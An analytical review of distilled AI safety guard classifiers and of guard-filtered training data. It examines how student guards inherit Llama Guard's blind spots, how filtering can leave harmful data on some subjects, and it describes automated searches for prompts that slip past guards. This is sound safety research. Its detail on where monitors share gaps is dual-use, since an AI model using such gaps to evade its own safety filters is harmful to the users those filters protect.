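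Training with the real teacher often made the students only slightly more like it. Where the effect was substantial, agreement with the teacher's wrong answers usually rose more than agreement with its right ones, and the difference grew with the weight given to the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety concern. The difference is less alarming than it sounds, because two good classifiers already agree on most of the items that one of them gets right, so that agreement has little room to rise. If a control model matches 95% of the teacher's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, agreement can rise by at most 5 points on the right answers but by up to 60 on the wrong ones. Still, the extra agreement on wrong answers consists of copied errors, and for guards some of these would be harmful items that both teacher and student miss.

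### Agreement on harmful content

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the student could replace its teacher, Llama Guard 3, in automated searches for harmful prompts. They trained a prompt generator to obtain high harm scores from a small classifier, then had Llama Guard 3 score 1,024 of the resulting prompts together with a chatbot's replies. When the HarmAug student guided the search, it gave the prompts an average score of 0.83 during training, and Llama Guard 3 later gave them 0.82. When two unrelated classifiers, HateBERT and RoBERTa-R4, guided the search, each gave the resulting prompts an average of 0.84, but Llama Guard 3 gave them 0.00.

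The paper calls Llama Guard 3 the "oracle" in this experiment, but the 0.82 measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. If the student had learned from its teacher to flag a kind of harmless text, the generator could have produced a lot of that text, and both models would have scored it highly. The experiment also can't reveal harmful content that both models miss, because the generator searches only for content that the student flags.

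The contrast with the two unrelated classifiers is less impressive than it seems, because both detect hate speech and their F1 scores on HarmBench are 0.14 and 0.03. A search guided by either one would naturally find prompts other than the requests for dangerous help that a guard is meant to detect. WildGuard would have been a better comparison. If prompts that WildGuard flags also averaged around 0.8 with Llama Guard 3, the student's agreement with its teacher would be no more than expected from any two competent guards.

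Neither the student nor Llama Guard 3 recognized harmful content in encoded text at first. After further training, only the student learned to recognize it well.

Developers can use the student as a ready-made guard through a Mozilla library. The library's documentation page *HarmAug-Guard* describes it as a classifier distilled from a much larger safety model. Because Llama Guard 3 was its teacher, running the two together would not give a fully independent second opinion. Still, the recall figures on ToxicChat suggest that the student would catch a good deal that Llama Guard 3 misses.

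### Meta's phone-sized guard

Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 also learned from a teacher and from labels at the same time. To shrink Llama 3.2 1B, Fedorov and colleagues pruned it to 12 layers and cut the output layer from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 a guard needs. They quantized each weight to four bits, or 16 possible values, and simulated this loss of precision during training so the model could adapt to it.

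During training on Meta's labeled data, the student also learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the output tokens, which cover both the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict and the harm categories. This distillation produced the 1.3-point F1 gain mentioned earlier.

The labels and the teacher were much less independent here than in HarmAug. The student's training data included the English conversations from the first Llama Guard, which Meta had also used for the teacher, Llama Guard 3-8B. If Meta's annotators consistently mislabeled a type of request, the student could learn the mistake from both the labels and the teacher. In HarmAug, the WildGuardMix labels might at least have differed from Llama Guard 3's verdicts.

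The paper names both Llama Guard 2-8B and Llama Guard 3-8B as the teacher, but Llama Guard 3-8B is more plausible. Meta's documentation for the finished model names it, and the student uses 13 harm categories, while Llama Guard 2 had only 11. Llama Guard 3's errors are therefore probably the best place to start looking for inherited ones.

The table shows some of Meta's test results for the student and Llama Guard 3-8B.

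| Test | F1: Llama Guard 3-8B | F1: student | False-positive rate: Llama Guard 3-8B | False-positive rate: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 | 0.904 | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.943 | 0.873 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Italian | 0.873 | 0.897 | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Thai | 0.834 | 0.831 | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| Hindi | 0.871 | 0.564 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| XSTest | 0.884 | 0.737 | 4.4% | 15.2% |

The student's false-positive rate is higher than the teacher's in all ten languages that Meta tested. In English it is more than twice as high, so at least half of the student's false positives must be on items that the teacher labels correctly. These errors can't have come from the teacher's verdicts on those items. The small model's limited capacity is a more likely cause, especially in Hindi, where the student does badly even though the teacher does well.

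Apart from XSTest, these tests use Meta's internal data, so outsiders can't check which items both models get wrong. The labels may also have the same biases as the training data, which would hide some mistakes both models make.

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison on public data. It tested Llama Guard 3-1B, an uncompressed sibling of the phone model, against Llama Guard 3-8B on WildGuardMix. The smaller guard was wrong and the larger one right on 5.09% of the items. F1 was 0.670 for the smaller guard and 0.705 for the larger, and would be 0.810 if one could pick the correct verdict whenever either guard gave it. These figures imply that the larger guard also misjudges between 48% and 64% of the items that the smaller one gets wrong. This overlap includes both false alarms and misses, and some of it surely comes from hard or mislabeled items that an unrelated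 guard would also get wrong.

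## Classifiers trained on Llama Guard verdicts alone

HarmAug's student had a second source of labels, which probably helped it avoid many of Llama Guard 3's mistakes. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers almost entirely on Llama Guard 3 8B's verdicts. They had it label about 97,000 prompts and overrode or dropped only about 2% of its verdicts. On average, the best students perform much like their teacher. The one that writes its verdict as text missed 29% of the harmful test prompts, and the teacher missed 26%. The students are also weak on hate and defamation, as the teacher is, and may have inherited this weakness. But the study doesn't report how often teacher and student miss the same prompts.

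### Choosing a teacher and collecting its verdicts

The labeled prompts come from 19 public datasets, including WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and Anthropic's harmlessness data. The paper lists 24, but five were used only for testing. The students sorted prompts into seven categories of harm, which Cruz Filho and colleagues made by merging the twelve hazards of AILuminate, a public safety standard. Llama Guard 3's categories follow a closely related list, so most of its codes translate directly.

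To pick a teacher, the researchers compared several candidate guards on their test benchmark by macro-F1. This metric averages the F1 scores for the seven categories, weighting rare and common categories equally. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest macro-F1, at 0.517, and the lowest false-positive rate, at 6.8%. It also produced labels for self-harm and sensitive information, which the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B reportedly almost never did. Guards with more than 8 billion parameters did not run efficiently on the available hardware, so it is unknown whether a larger teacher would have produced better students.

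The final results don't fit this account very well, since the 1B guard has an F1 of 0.616 on self-harm and scores higher than the 8B guard on sensitive information. The selection run probably used a different sample or different settings, because the 8B guard's false-positive rate also changed, from 6.8% to 4.8%.

The test labels came from the creators of the test datasets, not from Llama Guard. Choosing the teacher by its score on the same benchmark may make it look slightly better than it is, but doesn't make the labels less reliable.

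Llama Guard 3 took about eight hours to label the corpus. To fit it on a small graphics card, the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each, and they cut every prompt off at 512 tokens. Meta found that compressing Llama Guard 3 to eight bits barely affected it, changing its F1 on English prompts from 0.947 to 0.950, but the model card has no results for four bits. Some of the errors in the labels may therefore come from the compression or the missing text.

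Other labels in this corpus may be better than usual. Meta trained Llama Guard 3, the teacher, on prompts from the same Anthropic collection that supplied part of the corpus. For any prompts that appear in both, the teacher may have reproduced labels it learned from Meta's annotators.

The students learned only from the verdicts and category codes, not from the teacher's probabilities.

### Two blind spots in the teacher's labels

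The researchers derived an expected category for each prompt from the source datasets' own labels. They left these categories out of training but compared them with the teacher's verdicts and found two consistent disagreements.

In one case, the researchers added the privacy category to all 1,711 synthetic texts containing personal information, mostly financial, because Llama Guard 3 often failed to mark them as sensitive. It's debatable whether Llama Guard 3 was wrong. Meta's privacy category covers replies that reveal nonpublic information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security. A user who pastes an invoice into a chat reveals personal data but doesn't obviously break that rule.

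The other disagreement is harder to excuse, because Llama Guard 3 labeled as safe about 241 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, whose creators wrote them to be harmful. The researchers passed these prompts to the 1B guard, which flagged roughly 140, and trained the students on its labels for those. They took categories for 11 more from the datasets' own labels and dropped the remaining 90.

The 1B guard also missed about 101 of the 241 prompts that the 8B guard had missed, or 42%. If the two guards' misses were independent, the 1B guard would miss about 42% of all the prompts in the two collections. The paper doesn't give that overall rate, but it was probably much lower, because most of these prompts are blunt requests. The overlap could come from shared training data, since Meta trained both guards on the first Llama Guard's English data, but prompts that are hard for any guard would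 produce the same kind of overlap.

Dropping the 90 prompts also removed the examples from which the students could have learned the most about this gap. The researchers knew these prompts were harmful and lacked only a category for them. A student that only classified prompts as safe or unsafe could have learned from all 90.

Cruz Filho and colleagues trained a small network, TextCNN, with and without the overrides to measure their effect. Without the overrides, its recall fell from 48.7% to 47.8% and its false-positive rate rose from 16.7% to 17.3%. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.422 to 0.443 on one part of the test and fell from 0.534 to 0.521 on another. The researchers treat these changes as noise, which seems right. The same kind of network scores 0.451 and 0.502 on those two parts in the main results, so its scores vary more between runs than they do when the overrides are removed.

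This comparison doesn't show that the blind spots are harmless, because the researchers ran it only once per version, on a network that misses half of all harmful prompts. They also report no separate score for sensitive information, the category that most of the overrides changed. In the main results, three stronger students trained by the same method have F1 scores of 0.366 to 0.424 in that category, compared with the teacher's 0.389. Learning to recognize personal data in an invoice may not help a model much in recognizing a request for someone's home address.

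### How reweighting changes what a student learns

About 68% of the corpus is labeled safe, and only about 1,300 prompts are labeled self-harm. A student can get a low average loss on such data by almost never predicting self-harm. To prevent this, the researchers gave extra weight to the positive examples in each category:

w = √(number of negative examples / number of positive examples), up to a maximum of 12

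For self-harm, w is about 8, so the loss penalizes failing to flag a prompt with that label about eight times as heavily as wrongly flagging one without it.

This changes which of the teacher's misses a student should copy. Suppose the teacher flags a share r of some recognizable kind of self-harm prompt. If the student gives all such prompts the score q, its average loss on them is

−w r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

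This is lowest at q = wr / (wr + 1 − r), which is above 0.5 when r > 1 / (1 + w). With a weight of 8, an ideal student therefore flags the whole group if the teacher catches more than one in nine of these prompts, compared with more than half at a weight of 1.

So reweighting can keep a student from learning many partial blind spots, but not a complete one, because when r is zero, q is zero for any weight. It also makes the student flag a whole group of harmless prompts if the teacher wrongly labels more than one in nine of them as self-harm.

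Reweighting made by far the largest difference in the TextCNN experiments. Removing it cut recall from 48.7% to 26.0% and the false-positive rate from 16.7% to 9.0%. Raising the decision threshold would also lower both.

By contrast, more verdicts from the same teacher hardly helped. When the researchers added 22,332 prompts from datasets that don't allow commercial use, recall rose by 1.3 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 2.7. One would expect this if most of the remaining errors were systematic, because extra data averages out only random errors. But the network may also have been too small to learn more.

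### Scores of the teacher and its students

The six students range from a model that only counts short sequences of words and characters to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba language model that the researchers fine-tuned with an adapter. DistilBERT and MiniLM are compact models related to BERT, and BiLSTM and TextCNN are simpler networks. These four give a separate score for each category, while Qwen writes its verdict as text, as Llama Guard does.

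The test set has 600 harmless prompts and 5,761 harmful ones, which are split into three parts. The development part combines three small datasets. The other two parts are AILuminate, the public sample of the standard's prompts, which represents all categories well, and ALERT, which contains 3,000 adversarial prompts. The table shows macro-F1 on each part at a threshold of 0.5. The paper gives the number of missed prompts for only three models.

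| Model | Parameters | Development | AILuminate | ALERT | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.545 | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.598 | 11.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.508 | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 29.2% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 22.9% |
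| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.532 | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | – |
| Word-count model | – | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | – |
| BiLSTM | about 4 million | 0.451 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% | – |
| TextCNN | about 4 million | 0.435 | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% | – |

The macro-F1 scores could be off by roughly 0.02 to 0.04 in either direction. The teacher is probably better than Qwen and DistilBERT on AILuminate, but DistilBERT's lead on ALERT could be due to chance, so Cruz Filho and colleagues claim only that the student matches its teachers on adversarial text.

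The macro-F1 columns favor models that flag too much, because the parts of the test they cover contain no harmless prompts. This helps explain how a model that only counts words scores within 0.03 of the teacher on AILuminate. The word-counting model also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones on the surface.

Qwen has the lowest false-positive rate, but it raised only six fewer false alarms than the teacher (23 against 29). The paper concludes that Qwen's rate is statistically clearly lower than both Llama Guards', although its confidence intervals support that only for the 1B guard. The students also had an advantage on this measure, because the harmless test prompts came from the same datasets as part of their training data.

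DistilBERT missed 1,319 harmful prompts and the teacher missed 1,520, so DistilBERT caught at least 201 that the teacher missed. Its recall was therefore higher than the teacher's, although Cruz Filho and colleagues call the teacher "a ceiling" for its students. DistilBERT also raised more than twice as many false alarms, 62 against 29, so the reweighting may just have made it flag prompts more readily. The study doesn't report AUPRC, which would show whether DistilBERT also ranks prompts better.

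### Hate, defamation and harmful advice

Any weaknesses the students inherited from the 8B guard should be easiest to see where that guard differs from the 1B guard. The next table gives F1 by category on the AILuminate prompts.

| Category | Prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | Llama Guard 3 1B | Qwen | DistilBERT | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.703 | 0.668 |
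| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 | 0.463 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.366 | 0.424 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.354 | 0.323 | 0.296 |

The two Llama Guards differ by more than 0.1 in only two categories. The 8B guard is better on physical harm, where all three students also beat the 1B guard, even though the largest student is half that guard's size. The 8B guard is worse on hate and defamation, where all three students score below both guards. This is what one would expect if the students had learned the teacher's strength in one category and its weakness in the other.

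The 1B guard scores much higher on hate and defamation than DistilBERT or MiniLM, and a general tendency to flag more prompts does not seem to explain the gap. DistilBERT flags about as many harmless prompts as the 1B guard, and MiniLM flags nearly twice as many.

About half of the 200 prompts probably concern defamation, since the AILuminate sample has 1,200 prompts across twelve hazards and the category totals fit 100 per hazard. Meta defines defamation as a verifiably false statement likely to damage a living person's reputation, and warns that judging it may require up-to-date factual knowledge. A request to write a smear often contains no statement to check, so a guard that follows this definition could reasonably label it safe. The 1B guard has the same definition, though, so the wording alone can't explain why it does so much better.

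The evidence that the students inherit the teacher's weaknesses is still only suggestive. The students score 0.07 to 0.10 below the teacher on sexual content, a larger drop than on hate and defamation, even though the teacher is not especially weak on sexual content. Small models evidently lose accuracy for other reasons too. If a DistilBERT trained on the 1B guard's verdicts scored around 0.6 on hate and defamation, the 8B guard's labels would be the likely cause of the students' weakness in those categories.

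Cruz Filho and colleagues offer a different explanation for poor performance in some categories, based mainly on harmful advice. On the full benchmark, the 8B guard has an F1 of about 0.20 and a recall of about 0.14 in this category, and a student with 4 million parameters does just as badly. They argue that when models of such different sizes and designs all fail, the simplest explanation is the category's definition. They had extended the standard's "specialized advice" category to cover other harm delivered as advice. Models mostly labeled such prompts safe or treated them as illicit acts, and the researchers now recommend returning to the narrower definition.

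They are probably right about the definition, but the agreement among the students is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them learned from the same verdicts. Llama Guard 3 has no code for the broader kind of harmful advice, so even a very capable student would have seen few examples of it. The problem may have started with the definition and reached the students through the teacher's labels. The argument also doesn't apply to hate and defamation, where the failure isn't uniform.

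Testing an unrelated guard would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers left out Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian because those guards' categories don't match the seven in the study. The mismatch is a good reason not to compare scores by category, but it matters less for measuring whether a guard flags a harmful prompt at all.

The tendency to name only one category per unsafe verdict is a much clearer example of an inherited trait, though it has little to do with safety. Llama Guard 3 named two categories in only 13 of its 25,997 unsafe labels on the commercially usable data, and Qwen never did so on the entire benchmark. The students with separate scores for each category were trained on the same labels but named two or three categories in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts, so whether a student inherited the tendency depended on its design as well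 as on the labels.

### How many misses the teacher and student share

Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful prompts, and Qwen missed 1,683. If their misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be

5,761 × (1,520 / 5,761) × (1,683 / 5,761) ≈ 444

Based on the totals, the number could be as low as zero or as high as 1,520. If it is 1,520, Qwen missed every prompt its teacher missed and at least 163 others.

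Even two unrelated guards' misses would not be fully independent, because some prompts are hard for all guards. If all the misses fell on the hardest half of the harmful prompts, and the two models' misses were independent within that half, the expected number of joint misses would double to 888 without any inheritance. The table shows what each of these numbers would imply for a developer who ran both models and blocked everything that either one flagged.

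| Joint misses | Harmful prompts caught by the pair | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 444 | 92.3% | The student mostly makes its own mistakes, and few of the teacher's carried over |
| 888 | 84.6% | Shared difficulty and inheritance are both plausible |
| 1,520 | 73.6% | The student misses everything its teacher misses and adds no protection |

A number near 444 would be surprising for a student trained almost entirely on its teacher's verdicts. A number near 1,520 would strongly suggest copying, but a control would still be needed.

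The paper doesn't report how many prompts both Llama Guard 3 and a student missed. Cruz Filho and colleagues stored every model's prediction for every test prompt, so they could count these joint misses without rerunning anything. They have announced the release of only the labeled corpus, which doesn't seem to be public yet. Others could use it to train similar students and compare them with Llama Guard 3, though this would take more work. The researchers list as a limitation that the teacher's blind spots propagate to the students and that their overrides fix only the two blind spots they could see. This is a reasonable expectation, but the study doesn't demonstrate it, because it includes neither a count of joint misses nor a student trained on other labels.

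Errors in the test labels could also inflate the count of joint misses. The researchers mapped each test dataset's categories onto their own seven and never checked the result against human judgment. They argue that a mapping mistake would affect all models equally, but that equal effect is what would add false joint misses. If the test set wrongly labels a harmless prompt as harmful, every guard that correctly labels it safe gets a miss, and two such guards get a joint miss.

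The researchers could build a control from data they already have. Each training prompt has an expected category, derived from the source datasets without Llama Guard 3. They could train a second Qwen on those categories, adjust its threshold so that it misses as many harmful prompts as the first, and count how many of the teacher's 1,520 misses each model shares. The source labels also contain errors and don't always fit the seven categories. But if the Qwen trained on the teacher's verdicts shared 1,200 of those misses and the other shared 800, the teacher's labels would be the best explanation for most of the difference.

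## Guard verdicts used to filter data or choose annotators

Developers use guard models to remove unsafe items from training data, and NVIDIA chose annotators by their agreement with one. When a guard filters data, the harmful content it misses stays in as an example of acceptable content, and the harmless content it wrongly flags is removed. The choice of guard matters a lot, since four guards in one comparison flagged between 1.21% and 12.76% of the same 7.94 million images. Using a guard to choose annotators gives it less influence on the trained model, and probably passes on its general leaning but few of its specific mistakes.

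### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chatbot replies, 100 of them harmful, and deletes every reply that a guard flags. The guard misses most replies that help someone spy on a partner, and it flags most harmless answers about medication.

| Subject of the reply | Harmful, before | Harmless, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner's messages | 25 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
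| Medication doses | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Everything else | 75 | 840 | 0 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 20 | 860 |

The filter cuts the harmful share from 10% to 2.3% overall, but only from 71% to 67% among replies about a partner's messages. An assistant trained on the remaining data would therefore mostly learn to help with such requests. It would also have only 10 medication answers to learn from instead of 50.

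If h is the harmful share before filtering, r the guard's recall and f its false-positive rate, the harmful share afterwards is

h(1 − r) / (h(1 − r) + (1 − h)(1 − f))

A developer has to apply this formula to each subject separately, because r and f vary by subject. In the example, recall is 80% overall but 20% on partners' messages. On any subject where the guard flags a larger fraction of harmless replies than of harmful ones, filtering raises the share of replies that are harmful.

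If a guard misses a harmful example while filtering data, a later model can learn from that example directly. Wrongly flagging a harmless example removes it from the data, so the later model's behavior in similar cases depends on its earlier training. These removals can still do real damage if the data will train another guard. For example, a filter that deletes harmless answers about medication removes the kind of counterexample that kept Fan and colleagues' guard from over-flagging.

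### Llama Guard 3 on clients' devices

*Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (Noh and Baek, 2025) provides real numbers for this calculation. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting weights to a server, which combines them. The server never has access to the data, so any data filter has to run on the devices.

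Noh and Baek simulated 20 clients with 1,000 replies each. In total, 6,000 replies were harmful and 14,000 were acceptable. The table shows how Llama Guard 3 performed on these replies before and after they fine-tuned it on 20,000 labeled examples. The last three rows are calculated from recall and precision.

| | Original Llama Guard 3 | Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5% | 73.7% |
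| Precision | 90.6% | 56.7% |
| Harmful replies removed | about 30 | about 4,420 |
| Acceptable replies removed | about 3 | about 3,380 |
| Harmful share of what remains | 29.9% | 12.9% |

The original guard would have left the data almost unchanged. Many of its "safe" verdicts were probably correct under Meta's policy, but Noh and Baek also count biased or controversial statements as harmful, so a guard can apply Meta's policy correctly and still miss much of what they want to remove.

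They filtered the data with the fine-tuned guard. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the unfiltered data cut its score on AdvBench, a test of whether a model avoids harmful replies, from 99.6% to 72.5%. With filtering, the score was 81.2%, so filtering prevented about a third of the loss. It prevented slightly less than a quarter when the clients' weights were combined by a different method. The small effect is unsurprising, since more than one in eight of the replies left after filtering was still harmful.

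The filter also deleted about 24% of the acceptable replies. Training on the clients' data had already lowered helpfulness, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10, from 6.8 to 2.7, and with the filter it fell to 2.4. Noh and Baek got much better results without a filter by having the model critique and revise its own replies according to written principles, then training it on the revisions. This brought the AdvBench score back to 96.2% and helpfulness to 5.8.

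### Verdicts attached as tags

Developers can also keep the flagged items and record the guard's verdict next to each one. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Magpie* for about 4 million synthetic instructions and replies. They gave Llama 3 Instruct models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models wrote a user's question and then answered it. Llama Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of the data.

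The paper suggests eight measures for selecting a subset, including length, difficulty and reply quality, but not the safety verdict. Users of the data can therefore ignore the verdicts or check flagged items with another guard, and a wrong verdict affects a later model only if someone filters by it.

The low rate of flagged items probably comes mostly from Llama 3's safety training, but it doesn't prove that the data are safe. Meta built Llama Guard 2 from Llama 3 8B, so the guard may miss some of the harmful content that related models generate. Measuring how often this happens would require labels from another source.

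*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) applied Magpie's tags to two large public collections for training assistants, Tulu-3-SFT-Mix and SmolTalk. Llama Guard 2 marked 97.4% of Tulu and 99.1% of SmolTalk as safe and flagged the rest, roughly 24,000 and 9,000 conversations. In one flagged conversation, the assistant gives harmless medical advice. In another, which the guard classified as a non-violent crime, a user asks for technical help building a casino-style game.

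Djuhera and colleagues attribute most of the flags to an overly sensitive guard. The casino verdict looks like a mistake. The medical one is less clear, because specialized advice is one of Llama Guard 2's eleven categories, and the guard may have applied its policy correctly. Either way, filtering would remove a useful answer from the training data.

The evidence for over-flagging consists of examples, without a count of how many flags were wrong. The audit also can't identify harmful conversations that the guard missed, because the guard's own tags don't mark them.

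Filtering by these tags would have removed few conversations, but possibly a large share of those on certain subjects. Djuhera and colleagues found that flags weren't concentrated in any type of task, with at most 2.6% of conversations flagged in any SmolTalk category. Their categories, such as editing, math and information seeking, are too broad to show whether the guard flagged a large share of the medical questions. They selected conversations for their own collection, TuluTalk, by quality and type of task and didn't filter by the safety tag, so these false alarms didn't affect it.

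### Assistants trained on replies that a guard approved

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, used a guard's verdicts to filter safety training data for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that includes jailbreak attempts, and had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write five replies to each. They kept an instruction only if Llama Guard judged all five replies safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 pairs of instructions and replies.

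Requiring five safe verdicts protects well against random misses, but not against kinds of harmful replies that the guard always misses. If all five replies to an instruction are harmful and the guard misses 30% of harmful replies at random, the chance that it misses all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The rule also increases false alarms. If the guard randomly flagged 4% of harmless replies, the rule would delete 18% of the instructions whose replies were all harmless.

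Jiang and colleagues had good reason to choose Llama Guard. On 272 replies they had labeled themselves, it was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for OpenAI's Moderation API and 80.9% for a classifier from HarmBench. It still misjudged about 32 of the replies, even though they had already removed 88 that were too ambiguous to label.

They used the same guard, Llama Guard, to grade the models they trained. On StrongReject, a set of requests that violate typical safety policies, the share of replies it judged safe rose from 36.4% to 53.4% for one model and from 46.6% to 62.3% for another. The real gains could be smaller, because if the models learned to give a kind of harmful reply that Llama Guard misses, it would count those replies as safe.

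Any such advantage was small compared with the effect of the replies. Jiang and colleagues also trained both models on the same instructions with safe replies from GPT-3.5, and Llama Guard classified 95.2% and 98.1% of the models' replies to StrongReject as safe. That training badly damaged the models' coding ability, which training on SafeChain preserved.

Other researchers have reused the filtered data. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes using it to train reasoning models for safety and comparing it with much shorter refusals. The paper prints one SafeChain example in which the model reasons at length about a request for classified FBI information before declining. Developers who train on SafeChain can inherit the gaps in Llama Guard's coverage without running the guard.

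These gaps matter most if the same guard later monitors the assistant. Suppose an assistant complies with 10% of harmful requests and its guard misses 20% of harmful replies. If the two failures are independent, 2% of harmful requests lead to a harmful reply that the guard misses. But if the assistant complies mainly with the kinds of requests the guard missed in the training data, the figure could approach 10%, and the guard would add almost no protection.

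One could test whether filtering creates shared blind spots by filtering the same data with two unrelated guards and training an assistant on each version. If it does, each guard should miss more of the harmful replies from the assistant trained on the data it filtered than from the other assistant. The comparison is necessary because guards and assistants can fail together for other reasons, as Qwen3Guard and the chatbot in Karne's tests may have done.

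### Four guards and the same images

The most detailed comparison of filters comes from image generation. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on different subsets of 7.94 million synthetic images. They used four image guards to label all of these images and 1.5 million real photographs from the web.

| Guard | Synthetic images flagged | Real photographs flagged |
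|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21% | 0.94% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72% | 1.07% |
| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.43% | 1.18% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.76% | 3.38% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision would have removed about a million synthetic images and LlavaGuard only 96,000. The guards also differ in which images they flag. According to a calculation from the published overlaps, each of the other three guards classified as safe more than half of the 96,000 images that LlavaGuard flagged, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, which flagged over ten times as many images overall. LlavaGuard passed about 80,000 images that at least two of the other guards flagged.

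The choice of filter determines both how much content stays in the data and what kind. Some of the guards' disagreements reflect their different policies rather than mistakes. The guards' rates are closer together on real photographs, so the range from 1.21% to 12.76% may be unusually wide.

To measure the effect on the generator, Friedrich and colleagues gave it 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to elicit unsafe images, and used LlavaGuard to judge the results.

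| Training data | Images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 7.94 million | 20.6% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Safe according to all four guards | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard, smaller sample | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Safe according to all four guards, smaller sample | 769,000 | 13.8% |

Filtering out everything that any guard flagged removed another 1.15 million images, most of them flagged only by Llama Guard 3 Vision. This lowered the rate of unsafe outputs by three percentage points, or by 1.5 points when the two selections were the same size. Even with the strictest filter, 13.6% of outputs were unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can compose unsafe images from elements of safe ones. If they are right, a trained model's harmful outputs are not reliable evidence that its data filter missed something.

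Because LlavaGuard both filtered the data and judged the outputs, it could have missed the same kinds of unsafe images both times. But the other three guards also found fewer unsafe outputs from the generator trained on LlavaGuard's selection than from the one trained on unfiltered data, so the measured benefit did not depend on LlavaGuard's judgments alone. LlavaGuard flagged a sixth of the outputs from a generator trained only on images it had approved, so in this case the guard that filtered the data could still detect some of the resulting model's unsafe outputs.

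### A jury chosen for its agreement with WildGuard

NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guard started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Llama Guard, but WildGuard still influenced its training labels through the choice of annotators.

As with the first Aegis, Ghosh and colleagues had people label whole conversations. A "safe" label also applied to the assistant's reply, but the reply in an "unsafe" conversation could still be safe, because the assistant might have refused the user's harmful request. The researchers therefore needed separate labels for replies in unsafe conversations, and WildGuard's license kept them from using its verdicts.

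The researchers considered four general-purpose language models and eight prompt templates. The templates described the harm categories in different ways and contained either the full conversation or only the reply. The researchers ran them on 2,000 random samples and compared the verdicts with WildGuard's. They chose a jury of Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 27B, whose majority vote decided each label. The fourth candidate, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, usually gave similar labels to the two Mistral models, and the jury matched WildGuard slightly better without it.

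Selecting a jury this way can favor one that shares WildGuard's mistakes over one that is more accurate. Suppose WildGuard is wrong on 200 of the 2,000 samples, and there are two possible juries.

| | Wrong verdicts | Mistakes shared with WildGuard | Accuracy | Agreement with WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury X | 160 | 0 | 92% | 82% |
| Jury Y | 200 | 150 | 90% | 95% |

Jury X is more accurate and makes none of WildGuard's mistakes, but a developer looking for agreement with WildGuard would choose jury Y. A developer who compared the juries with human labels would have chosen jury X. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the developers of the Apertus language model tested several classifiers on samples labeled by volunteers, chose one based on Qwen3-32B, and used it to label their full dataset.

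However, the selection can't have passed on much detail about WildGuard. With four models, each either left out or paired with one of eight templates, there are only 9⁴ − 1 = 6,560 possible juries. Choosing among them determines which candidates' mistakes enter the data, but it can't introduce a mistake that none of the candidates makes. A student trained on thousands of WildGuard's verdicts could learn far more specific errors.

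The jury labeled only replies from conversations that people had marked unsafe, so it did not affect the prompt labels. Within those conversations, it could mislabel a harmful reply as safe or a refusal as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the jury may have added its own biases.

They also trained versions of their guard with other labels for the replies. The table shows F1 on two sets of replies, with WildGuard's own scores for comparison.

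| Source of the reply labels | WildGuardMix test | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Human label for the whole conversation | 0.511 | 0.521 |
| Jury | 0.757 | 0.883 |
| WildGuard | 0.758 | 0.926 |
| *WildGuard itself* | 0.754 | 0.947 |

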